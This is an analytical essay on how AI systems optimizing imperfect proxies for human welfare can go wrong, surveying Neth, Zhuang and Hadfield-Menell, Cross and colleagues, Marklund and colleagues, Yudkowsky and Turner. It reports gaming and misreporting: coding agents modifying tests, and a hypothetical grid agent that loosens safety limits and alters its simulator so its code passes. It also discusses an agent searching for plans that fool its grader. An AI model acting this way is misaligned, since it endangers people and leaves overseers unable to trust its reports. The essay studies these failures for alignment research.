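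Yudkowsky is right that the scenario contains no contradiction, but his example shows only that the training data are consistent with the wrong rule. How likely an AI is to learn that rule depends on what its learning process favours, and on this point Hibbard's optimism has held up fairly well. A present-day language model can easily distinguish a drawing of a smile from a happy person. But an AI can have the right concept and still pursue something else. The machines that Hibbard proposed in 2001 are rewarded for expressions of happiness, so even one that fully understood the difference between smiling and being happy would still be rewarded for producing smiles.

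### Lasers and acid

Developers could try to avoid such failures by restricting an AI to actions like those in its training data, but then it could hardly do better than people already do. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the difficulty with an AI trained to cure cancer. Its training examples show surgeons cutting out tumours, and each operation has a score that roughly reflects how many cancerous cells remained. The AI can imitate the surgeons with a scalpel, remove the growth more thoroughly with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid. The laser and the acid are both unlike anything in the training examples, and both score better than the scalpel, with the acid scoring highest.

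Armstrong suggests looking at what else accompanied high scores in the examples. Patients whose operations went well tended to survive, live for years afterwards, and thank the surgeon. If the AI raises the score only in ways that preserve these features, it can use the laser but not the acid.

Unfortunately, the AI will also preserve features that nobody wants. Patients who live longer are more likely to develop dementia, for example, so the AI would avoid reducing that risk. People would have to tell it which features matter, and even good features can be taken too far. Freedom from pain normally goes with a good life, but the surest way to prevent all pain is to keep someone permanently drugged. Armstrong would have the AI stop increasing a feature when its correlation with the others starts to break down. This should catch the sedative in the old person's kitchen if the AI also tracks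 whether she still talks to her friends, but it may not if the AI tracks only quiet nights and contented answers.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

A proxy that merely becomes uninformative in unfamiliar conditions needn't do much harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect worse: the things people value compete for resources.

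In their model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes. True welfare V increases with every attribute, but so does a cost function C, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The proxy U depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it includes. An AI gradually changes the world, moving only through feasible states, until U is as high as it can be.

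Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy's value, so the AI would not yet have reached the maximum.

Neth points out that this proof works even if the proxy measures nothing of value. Suppose V depends only on x, and the proxy is a different quantity y that usually accompanies x. Maximizing y will drive x to its minimum if the two compete for resources. For example, smiles and happiness normally go together, but filling a galaxy with smiley faces would use up matter and energy that people could have used to live.

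The proof assumes that giving up some of any attribute always frees resources, but the things people value often support each other. People who sleep well are easier to make happy, for example, so an AI that maximized happiness alone would have a reason to protect their sleep. That reason would last only until the AI found a less resource-intensive way to make people happy without sleep, and the harder it searches, the more likely it is to find one.

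Driving the omitted attributes to their minimum isn't always a mistake, even within the model. In one of Neth's examples, x + y can't exceed 5, true welfare is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Resources do twice as much good in y as in x, so the best policy is to put everything into y, which is also what maximizing the proxy does.

More often the process helps at first and then does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and the community's well-being. V is the sum of these four attributes, and because users have limited attention, the sum of the attributes' squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

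Suppose that revenue and engagement each start at 2, that diversity and community well-being each start at 6, and that nothing can fall below 0. V is then 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, it can bring all four attributes to 5 and V to 20, the highest possible value. But the proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, is only 10 at that point and can still rise to 14.1. If the system keeps maximizing the proxy, it ends with no diversity, no community well-being, and a V of 14.1, below its starting value.

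Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns how bad the final state can be. Consider the set of states that satisfy C ≤ 0 and have at least a given level of V. Suppose this set is compact for every level, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push V below any level you choose, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also proved the converse, that if the set is not compact for at least one level, this guarantee fails for some proxies.

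Neth's example shows why the loss has no limit. In it, V is happiness x plus beauty y, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. If beauty can't go below 0, maximizing happiness brings both happiness and V to 4.25. If beauty can go down to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, while V falls to −5.7. An AI that maximizes happiness will give up ten units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness because beauty has no weight in its proxy.

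### When does an incomplete proxy leave people worse off?

Neth argues that this compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it implies only that V would fall if omitted attributes could get low enough, and in the actual world they may not be able to. For example, if beauty can't go below 0, the condition still holds, but a world that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty improves slightly.

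The condition is too strong because it fails whenever V has a lower limit. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) keeps V between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. The best feasible state stays the same, and maximizing happiness still ends in the same corner. But every state now has a V above 0, including states with beauty at minus a million, so the set of states with C ≤ 0 and V ≥ 0 extends to infinity and is not compact.

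Neth proposes two conditions that avoid these problems. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest possible V has at least one omitted attribute above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't lead to a best feasible state, because it drives all omitted attributes to their minimum. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy will then leave people worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

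The example of happiness and beauty satisfies Minimal Balance because the best feasible state, with a V of 6.64, has equal amounts of both. If beauty is 0, which still uses 2^0 = 1 of the budget, neither happiness nor V can exceed log₂ 19, or 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds for any start with some beauty and a V above 4.25, a condition that (3, 3) meets but (2, 2) doesn't.

The model doesn't specify the route to the proxy's maximum. From (3, 3), one possible route is this:

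| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The starting point uses only 16 of the 20 available resource units, so the AI can first increase happiness without reducing beauty, and V rises. After that, it has to give up beauty to increase happiness, and each unit it gives up adds less happiness than the one before. The first unit adds 0.42 units of happiness, the second 0.17, and the third 0.08.

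If the AI held beauty at 3, it would stop after the first step, leaving V higher than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever an AI keeps every omitted attribute constant, and its proxy correctly values the others given those constants, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in V. They acknowledge that it is hard to keep an AI from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

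Without this restriction, whether the first steps help depends on which attributes are scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the welfare gained from slightly more of it, divided by the resources the increase requires. They prove that if a proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the AI doesn't waste resources, small enough improvements in the proxy also improve V.

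A world with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty uses all 20 units of resources, and adding a little happiness takes a quarter of the resources needed to add the same amount of beauty. Maximizing happiness there can raise V from 6 to 6.64 before V begins to fall. In a world with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, V is also 6 and all the resources are in use, but maximizing happiness lowers V from the start. V ends at 4.25 in both worlds. Whether a metric is a good guide can thus depend on the starting point and on how far optimization has gone, even when its definition stays the same.

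Neth thinks it plausible that human welfare satisfies Actual Balance, since the world is already somewhat well-rounded. Neth compares the condition to Chesterton's fence, the principle that we shouldn't remove something before we know why it is there. I find this convincing for some attributes but not others.

Few people would accept a life with no freedom, or one in the worst possible pain, in exchange for more of everything else. The condition therefore very probably holds for a proxy that omits freedom or pain, but probably not for one that omits the variety of food in the shops. It is also less likely to hold where people are already badly off, because a large gain in what the proxy measures could then outweigh the complete loss of something else.

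An incomplete proxy therefore tends to help when it covers what people most lack and the AI either stops early or can't affect what the proxy omits. It does harm when it omits something people can't do without and the AI has enough control to drive that thing to its minimum. Neth warns against counting on the AI's lack of control to prevent this, and considers remedies such as revising the proxy or stopping when things get worse. The theorems don't cover proxies that include everything but weigh it wrongly. They also describe only where optimization ends, not how long the early gains would last.

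## How accurate would an AI's idea of human welfare have to be?

A proxy that leaves out something people need can do great harm even if it is right about everything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a strong version of this claim in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, arguing that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values in detail. One of his examples is a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would look for the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

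Suppose the best experience is worth 10 the first time, and each repetition is worth half as much as the time before. An AI that doesn't account for boredom scores the experience at 10 every time, so having it a thousand times scores 10,000, although the true value is just under 20. A thousand different experiences worth 9 each would have a true value of 9,000, but the AI would reject them because they score 1,000 less.

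Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a mind to notice its mistake. Most possible agents that maximize a fixed goal would explore only as long as exploring helps them achieve it, then keep using the best option they had found. In his view, wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution that intelligence doesn't require.

Yudkowsky claims that "more than one possible 'single blow'" would be ruinous, not that every error would be. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose individual loss would eliminate most of the expected value of the future, but adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, we might want to be friends with it. So even in his view, getting some human values wrong would do much less damage than getting others wrong. The damage also depends on what the AI does with its values, since a weak system that doesn't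 account for boredom might only recommend a film someone has already seen.

Yudkowsky's examples leave out a whole dimension of value, much like the incomplete proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Cross and colleagues ask what happens when the AI's values are almost exactly right and so pass the researchers' checks. They call a value function catastrophic if unlimited optimization reduces expected V to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting distribution or optimization method.

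### One wrong score

The simplest model from Cross and colleagues has a finite number of states. People and the AI each score every state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best imaginable. Researchers can guarantee only that the AI's scores differ from people's scores, V, in at most a certain fraction of states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, so that V is below 1 everywhere, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy the guarantee if the guarantee allows even one wrong score. This proxy matches V except that it gives the worst state a score of 1. That state then has the highest score, so an AI that optimizes hard enough will end up there. If there are a million states, the proxy scores 99.9999 percent of them correctly.

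The test can be less strict if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then score every perfect state too low as well as the worst state too high. If 10,000 of the million states are perfect, that takes 10,001 wrong scores, an error rate of about 1 percent. This result assumes that V takes at least three different values. If the AI gave a score of 1 to the worst state and to all 10,000 perfect ones, and chose among them at random, it would have only a 1 in 10,001 chance of choosing the worst. This protection depends on scores being capped at 1. If the AI could give the worst state a score of 1.1, one error would again be enough.

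This construction also assumes that the AI's error gives the worst state the highest score, which a random error is very unlikely to do. Suppose that the best state has a V of 0.9 and that the AI scores one random state wrongly, with the false score equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. That state has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the highest score, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of both getting the highest score and being the worst state.

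If the AI gave random scores to 1 percent of the states, about 1,000 of those would score above 0.9, and it would almost certainly choose one of them. On average, the result would be no better than a random draw from all the states. That may be tolerable if the states are all sensible plans, but if they are all the possible arrangements of matter on Earth, almost none of them contain any living people.

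### A spike at the worst state

In their second model, Cross and colleagues treat each state as a point in a cube, with one dimension for each way the world can vary. V is continuous and runs from 0 at the worst state to 1 at the best. An AI's proxy now passes if the probability that it differs from V by more than some tolerance is below a set limit. However small the tolerance and the limit are, some catastrophic proxy will pass.

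We again start from V, lowering the highest scores and raising the lowest ones by at most half the tolerance so that no state scores exactly 0 or 1. We then add a thin spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and a second one elsewhere that falls to 0, which keeps the proxy on the same scale as V. The proxy now differs from V by more than the tolerance only inside the two spikes, and by making them thinner we can make the probability of sampling a state inside them as small as we like. Since the worst state is the only one with a proxy score of 1, unlimited optimization leads to it.

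In a world with many dimensions, even a fairly wide spike can go unnoticed. In ten dimensions, a round spike with a radius of one-tenth the cube's width fills only about one four-billionth of the cube. If the researchers tested a million states at random, they would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting either spike. Checking the worst state directly wouldn't solve the problem, because the spike could be at a nearby state that is almost as bad.

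A limit on the largest error in the AI's welfare score would be enough, but agreement on average is not. If the score is never wrong by more than 0.05 in any state the AI could bring about, the AI can overrate the state it chooses by at most 0.05 and underrate the best state by at most 0.05. Its choice is then at most 0.1 worse than the best attainable outcome. Most of the danger comes from overrating. An AI that underrates a few excellent states can still choose another good one, but it will choose a bad state if it overrates that state enough. Researchers can't establish a limit on the largest error by sampling, because the largest error may be in a region they never sample.

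### Every attribute at the wrong exchange rate

An AI might care about everything that people care about but trade one thing for another at the wrong rate. Cross and colleagues call its value function a tradeoff proxy. Like V, this function increases with every attribute, so the AI keeps raising attributes until it can't raise any of them without lowering another. The states where this is true make up the Pareto frontier.

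The frontier can include very lopsided states. One of their examples is an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Serving as many meals as possible, regardless of whether anyone likes them, is on the frontier because any improvement in the food would mean fewer meals. Cross and colleagues prove that if the set of feasible states is bounded, then for every point on the frontier, including the one that people like least, there is a tradeoff proxy that leads to it. No feasible state is at least as good as a frontier point in every attribute and better in one, so one can draw a surface that touches the feasible region only at that point. One can then construct a value function that treats everything on the surface as equally good and everything else in the region as worse.

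How wrong do the exchange rates have to be? In Neth's example, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, and 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. Suppose neither can fall below 0, and the AI's proxy includes both but gives beauty too little weight.

| Weight on beauty (correct weight: 1) | Happiness | Beauty | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
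| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

In this case at least, roughly correct weights are good enough. If the AI gives beauty half its correct weight, welfare is less than 3 percent below the best attainable. The AI has to undervalue beauty by a factor of about 20 before the result is as bad as leaving beauty out.

A tradeoff proxy also seldom leads to the worst state. If another feasible state is lower in at least one attribute and no higher in any other than the state the AI reaches, people like that other state even less. Total catastrophe is possible only if the feasible region contains a point that is neither better nor worse in this sense than any other point, and Cross and colleagues don't consider such regions very natural. But an AI that values every attribute could still sacrifice one of them completely, and if that attribute is freedom or the absence of pain,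 the result would be very bad for people even though a worse state exists.

### How much information does a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a proxy must convey about V to be safe. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designers fix the proxy before the AI learns about the world it will act in, and the AI then maximizes the proxy with full knowledge of that world.

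Marklund and colleagues judge the result against two baselines. In the first, a humanoid robot moves according to the output of an untrained neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot maximizes an objective that an untrained network has assigned at random. Its competence would cause a catastrophe, because it would use all of its ability to turn the world into something that people have no reason to like. They count a result as catastrophic if its average V falls below a threshold somewhere between these two baselines.

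Call the threshold t. Let b be the average V that results from maximizing an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. Their Theorem 1 states that if the AI achieves an average V of at least t, then the proxy must carry at least this much information about V:

(1/a) · [ t·log₂(t/b) + (1−t)·log₂((1−t)/(1−b)) ] bits

In each world that the designers consider possible, an AI that knew how that world works could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. The attainability a is the average of this maximum over all those worlds, for the outcome where the average is highest.

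A simple case shows why low attainability makes the requirement so large. Suppose the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designers don't know which, so a is 1/1,000. One outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a V of 1, and the rest have a V of 0. To achieve an average V of 0.5, the proxy must give the top score to a safe outcome in about half the groups. Picking out a safe outcome in one group takes about 10 bits, so a plain list for 500 groups would take about 5,000 bits. Here b is about 0.017 (an average of 0.001 plus half a standard deviation), so with t = 0.5 the theorem's lower limit is about 2,000 bits. The proxy needs this much information because it must cover hundreds of groups, even though only one will be attainable.

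Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be impractically large. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future history of prompts, data and test logs. They suggest that specifying one such history might take terabytes, and that the plan might need millions or billions of them. But their formula counts only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a billion is safe, 30 bits are enough, however long a full description would be. Even with an attainability of one in a billion, the plain list in the example above would take about 5 billion bits, or roughly 600 megabytes. Developers train large language models on far more text than that, although only some of it is informative about what people value.

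The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, knowing that one outcome is good doesn't help predict the value of any other, even one that differs only in the position of a teacup. Suppose instead that V follows one of about a million possible rules. Identifying the right rule takes 20 bits, which is also the most information any proxy could carry about V. The AI can then apply the rule to every outcome, whether there are a thousand groups or a trillion.

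Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the assumption in their Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into cells, with V the same throughout each cell but independent between cells. The formula is the same, except that attainability is now the probability that the AI can bring about some outcome in a cell. This probability is at least as high as for a single outcome, so the proxy may need less information.

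How much generalization lowers the limit depends on whether similar outcomes are attainable in the same worlds. Suppose a cell contains 10,000 outcomes, each attainable in one out of 1,000 possible worlds. If each outcome is attainable independently of the others, the AI can almost always reach at least one of them, and the theorem's lower limit in the example falls from about 2,000 bits to about 2. If they are all attainable in the same worlds, the limit doesn't fall at all. Marklund and colleagues make the second assumption in their coding example and conclude that generalization is unlikely to help much.

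That assumption seems too pessimistic for human welfare. People can be alive, free and out of pain in very many ways, and it would be surprising if all of them became impossible together. The theorem requires V to be constant across a cell, which it isn't for a cell this broad, but designers who want only to avoid catastrophe need every outcome in the cell to be acceptable, not equally good. Theorems 1 and 2 also assume that V is independent of what is attainable. But human values developed in the actual world, and many of them concern things it can provide, such as food and company. The theorems are better read as a warning about objectives that don't generalize than as an estimate of how much an AI would need to know about us.

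### Would training produce such a proxy?

Cross and colleagues concede that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. They say their spike is not particularly natural, and expect most natural proxies to be well aligned if the researchers' test is strict. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce.

One suggested probability distribution over proxies favours simple functions, since there is evidence that trained networks do. But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. Locating a spike to one decimal place in each of ten dimensions takes about 33 extra bits, which would make a proxy with that spike 10 billion times less likely than the same proxy without it. Yet "the same as V, except that the worst state counts as the best" is a short description in English. We can't use the theorem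 to estimate a probability without knowing which descriptions are short for a real training process.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that value is as fragile as Yudkowsky claims. Someone writing down what humans value might leave out consciousness or boredom, just as someone describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A network that has learned from photographs is unlikely to make that mistake. Its idea of a face will have flaws, but the faces it draws still look like faces. Likewise, an AI that has learned from an enormous record of human life would probably not miss that people get bored.

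Some researchers argue that many human concepts are natural abstractions, which summarize the world so well that almost any capable learner would arrive at them. "Tree" is a plausible example. If "a person whose life is going well" is another, an AI's version might match ours even far from its training data. But how well a life is going depends partly on what people care about. Pleasure, health and getting what one wants may each be a natural concept, in which case an AI could learn all of them perfectly and still optimize for the wrong one.

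The comparison with faces also concerns typical outputs. A network that draws faces tries to produce images like those in its training data, whereas an optimizer would look for the image that scores highest as a face, which can be very different. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found in 2015 that image classifiers could be highly confident about pictures that people can't recognize, and Marklund and colleagues cite this as an example of a benign failure. Networks have improved a great deal since then, so the finding is better evidence that the two tasks differ than that current networks would fail as badly. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or disappear with a slight change to the original argument. For the faces, one such change would be to ask about the highest-scoring image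 rather than a typical one.

Differences between people raise another problem for the fragility argument. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to minimize suffering. The two groups have similar brains and styles of thought, but if they could optimize the universe without limit, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. So if small differences in values are enough for catastrophe, most people should fear unlimited optimization by other people almost as much as by an AI. One could conclude that human values are too fragile to entrust to any such optimizer, or that the danger comes more from unlimited optimization than from slight errors in the AI's values.

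### Knowing what people value and acting on it

Current language models can explain why most people wouldn't consider a single experience on endless repeat a good future. An AI with this knowledge doesn't need anyone to write out human values from scratch, which makes that part of the old worry less pressing.

An AI can understand human values without being motivated by them. *Value is Fragile* argues against expecting a superintelligence with the wrong values to notice that they are wrong and rewrite them. Yudkowsky explains that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips. If it also understands boredom, it can use that knowledge to predict what people will do, but its goal gives it no reason to adopt the values it has learned about.

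The AI's knowledge of human values still helps, because developers may only have to connect its decisions to a concept it already has. If the right concept is one of a million inside the AI, 20 bits of information are enough to single it out. But training has to select the concept by example, and the examples may fit several concepts equally well, as with the smiling faces. The same examples could fit being well, seeming well and earning a rater's approval. More knowledge of human values doesn't remove this ambiguity, because an AI that understands people better also has a better concept of what they will approve of.

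Marklund and colleagues mention reports from 2026 of coding agents that modified the tests for their code to score better. They imagine a more capable agent that runs the software for an energy grid, with an objective based on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulation tests. In this scenario, most power cuts happen because safety systems shut the grid down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The agent could do both while fully understanding that the engineers want to avoid a catastrophic blackout, and the plan works because the agent understands the grid.

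Little direct evidence exists on how well language models judge welfare in unfamiliar cases. One test would be to search for the situations that a model rates most highly and ask people to judge them. This would be more informative than checking whether the model agrees with people about thousands of written dilemmas, which would not be enough because it measures average agreement, and a proxy that greatly overrates a few situations could still pass. Even a good result would apply only to the judgements the model gives when asked, and the AI might use different ones when it chooses what to do.

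## Would an AI's planning search exploit its own idea of human welfare?

An AI that judges nearly every situation correctly could still choose a bad plan, because planning is a search that may end at one of the few plans it misjudges. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a powerful planner will find such plans without meaning to. Alex Turner replies that this is true only of certain designs, and that an AI that values people's welfare has no reason to look for plans that fool it. They disagree partly about how an AI would think and partly about who decides what counts as being fooled.

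### How a neutral search finds errors

Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's Curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes people who try to convey their true values V to an AI. The AI ends up with a proxy U, which is higher than V for some plans and lower for others. It then looks for plans with a high U, and these are unusually likely to be plans for which U overstates V. The AI is only looking for a high U, unlike an evil genie who knows what you meant and looks for a way to grant only what you said.

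The worst overstatements tend to occur where the AI learned least about what people value. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates have a standard error of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard error of $100. Every estimate is right on average, yet an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate has about a 90 percent chance of choosing a losing one. On average, it expects to gain nearly $100 but loses about $17.

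An AI that compares more plans is more likely to exploit flaws in its idea of welfare, even if that idea stays equally accurate. Suppose that one plan in a million exploits a flaw and scores 100 without helping anyone, while all other plans score at most 10. An AI that compares 1,000 random plans has a 0.1 percent chance of finding an exploitative plan. The chance rises to 63 percent with a million plans, and with ten million the AI will almost certainly find one and choose it.

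The number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 1,000 three-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans. Turner adds that open-ended settings are harder to evaluate because more can happen in them. It would be hard to arrange the pieces in a video game so that a human judge feels compelled to give an absurdly high score, but a real-world plan could play on that judge's particular fears and desires.

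The AI doesn't have to list all these plans to find a flaw in U. If it improves one plan in small steps, any errors in U also affect which steps it takes.

This argument isn't a theorem, and Arbital acknowledges that nobody has convincingly worked out when the curse applies. If U and V follow a joint normal distribution, for example, the plan with the highest U still has the highest expected V. The smiling faces example suggests that the best plan for V can have an above-average U even when the best plan for U is worthless. An AI that maximized true happiness would produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only a 10^−30 fraction of the smiles it could produce, while an AI that maximized smiles would produce no happiness at all.

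A commenter on the article thinks the missing condition has to do with adversarial examples, inputs that cause a neural network to make confident mistakes. A feature such as happiness depends on a huge number of details, so an AI that can adjust all of them has many ways to make its own network detect happiness where there is none.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner accepts that the curse would ruin some designs. His *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) describes a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. Suppose she could make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy "value-child" and the second "evaluation-child".

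In an ordinary week, both boys do their homework. But if evaluation-child becomes very intelligent, he will look for whatever his model of his mother would rate most highly. That might be a plan so clever that it would confuse her into giving it top marks. To keep him working, his mother's judgement would have to be so reliable that the highest-rated plan he could imagine was one in which he works hard. Value-child doesn't need such a reliable judge because he isn't trying to get a high rating.

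Turner calls evaluation-child's motivation grader-optimization. A grader is any process that scores plans, and a grader-optimizer mainly aims for a high output from its grader. An agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer. If Turner thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he has used a grader, but he would be a grader-optimizer only if his goal in life were to find the plan he would evaluate as most fun.

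The term "grader-optimizer" also doesn't apply to every AI that developers graded during training. Training with a score changes how an AI thinks, but doesn't necessarily make it want a high score. And a grader-optimizer needn't tamper with anything physical. If its grader were "how highly Albert Einstein would rate this plan if he thought about it for a while", the AI could search for plans that would have misled Einstein, even though he is dead.

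Turner is about 95 percent confident that developers will fail to train a grader that an equally intelligent AI could not fool. He therefore advises against every design in which the AI aims for high marks from a grader, even a very wise one, and thinks that adding more graders would not help. He makes a partial exception for AIs that choose from a small set of actions, since few of those actions could fool the grader. He expects the problem to return if each action can be a three-paragraph description in English.

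### Values that steer the search

Turner's alternative treats values as shards. In his example, a person who values candy has a shard made up of thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for candy when they see it, planning to get some when they are hungry and a plan could lead to it, and salivating when someone mentions it. If you removed the tendency to salivate, the person would still like candy and wouldn't start exploiting their now imperfect idea of it.

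Turner concludes that it makes no literal sense to maximize a value such as caring about candy, because the value influences decisions and may not assign a number to anything. If you scanned the brain of someone who really does care about candy and searched for the input that makes their candy-related neurons fire most, you would probably find a strange stimulus rather than a future with lots of candy. In Turner's view, people's values guide their search for plans, but people aren't searching for ways to activate those values as strongly as possible.

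His third claim is that a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, will try to avoid being fooled. The agent's values influence all its decisions, including what to think about next. An AI that values diamonds could think about better ways to make them, or it could simulate in detail a hostile superintelligence that would persuade it that the simulation itself was producing diamonds. If it ran the simulation, it might give that plan the highest score it can represent. But it can predict beforehand that thinking about hostile superintelligences will not produce many diamonds, so it thinks about manufacturing instead.

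Similarly, an AI might consider searching for the arrangement of a person's life that its own idea of welfare would rate most highly. If it wants the person to be well and knows that this idea is unreliable in strange cases, it has a reason not to search that way.

Someone suggested to Turner that value-child might read about neuroscience, conclude that surgery would make him more hard-working, and die after asking a friend to operate on him. Turner agreed that this could happen, but he distinguished making such a mistake from what evaluation-child does, which is to search deliberately for mistakes in his mother's judgement.

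Wei Dai doubted that this difference is enough. He argued that humans, the main example of agents with shards, often talk themselves into cults and destructive ideologies. To be as capable as a whole society, an AI might have to search through as many ideas as a society does. Turner answered that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts, but he accepted that Dai's examples were a reason to think dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed.

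Turner also says that he considers at most three plans in a typical planning session. If one in ten million of the plans considered is dangerous, someone who considers three a day will come across a dangerous one about every 9,000 years, while an AI that considers a million a day will come across one every ten days. To be as safe as the person, the AI would have to be hundreds of thousands of times better at avoiding or recognizing such plans. Reflection might make it that much better, but a person's ordinary experience of planning is little evidence that it would.

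Dai also worried that an AI that restricts its search would lose out to one that doesn't. Turner thinks the opposite, because an AI that searched through all possible plans would spend effort finding the ones that fool it and more effort avoiding being fooled. An AI that never looked at those plans would use its resources better. This is a good argument against exhaustive search, which no real system could carry out anyway, but it is less clear that a system gains by searching only a little.

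### Inside the planning loop

To show what an agent that acts on its values might look like, Turner wrote a short program in pseudocode, which he describes as preliminary. It plans as follows:

1. Start with the plan of doing nothing. Predict its consequences with a world model, and let the diamond shard score them.
2. Sample five possible modifications from a learned generator of ideas.
3. Consider the modifications one at a time. If the shard scores the predicted consequences of one above those of the current plan, adopt it and return to step 2.
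4. When the generator can't find an improvement, carry out the plan, which may itself include another kind of search.

(In step 3, the printed code predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the modified one. This must be a slip, since no modification could then score higher.)

Although the program never compares all possible plans, it selects for the shard's output because it adopts a modification only if the score goes up. Suppose one of the five modifications would add one real diamond, another would add fifty imaginary ones because the shard scores it incorrectly, and the other three would add nothing. An agent that chose the highest-scoring modification would always pick the imaginary diamonds. Turner's agent takes the first improvement it finds, so it picks them half the time. This helps in a single round, but if the generator kept offering the same mixture, the agent's chance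 of avoiding the imaginary diamonds for twenty rounds would be about one in a million.

The agent also has trouble undoing such an error. Removing the imaginary diamonds would lower the plan's score, so the agent would reject that change unless it had since learned that they were imaginary.

The agent's safety therefore depends mostly on which ideas the generator produces and on whether the world model can predict that a plan would fool the shard. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought the program looked like an ordinary search for high-scoring plans, and asked Turner for a definition of grader-optimization that would exclude the program but include the designs Turner rejects.

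Turner first suggested that replacing his agent's diamond shard with a shard that cares about the output of a diamond grader would turn the agent into a grader-optimizer. Shah pointed out that the only change is that the agent uses its world model to predict the grader's evaluation of a plan instead of the number of diamonds the plan will produce. The planning is the same, and both agents need some way to notice when a plan relies on a trick. Shah thought that the grader-optimizer might work out fine if the grader had time to reflect and gave low marks to any plan that would trick or replace it.

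Turner replied that he should also have changed the generator. If training had rewarded an agent for high marks from the grader, the agent would have learned to think about the grader, and might, for example, plan to study how it works. If training had rewarded the agent for diamonds, its ideas would mostly concern diamonds. It might still come across an idea that fooled it, but only by accident.

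Turner also compared the planning loop with gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts a network in small steps to lower its error, but it doesn't reliably reach the lowest error possible. His collaborator Quintin Pope pointed to an experiment that compared training a language model of 1.4 billion parameters directly with training it to imitate a model of 7.1 billion parameters. Imitation reached a lower error, so direct training had not found the lowest one possible. Turner argued that one can't treat a series of small improvements as a search for the global maximum.

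Shah agreed with most of these details but didn't see how they changed the conclusion. If the two agents differ because of what training rewarded, then anyone defending Turner's design has to explain why training would produce the right agent. Shah asked why it wouldn't instead produce an "almost-value-child", who values challenging work and therefore enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

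Turner acknowledged that he had no satisfactory definition of grader-optimization and tried to summarize where they differed. The table gives his impression of both views.

| Design | Giving the AI the intended motivation | Getting good results from an AI that has it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI seeks high marks from a grader | Turner: very, very hard. Shah: hard | Turner: extremely hard. Shah: very hard |
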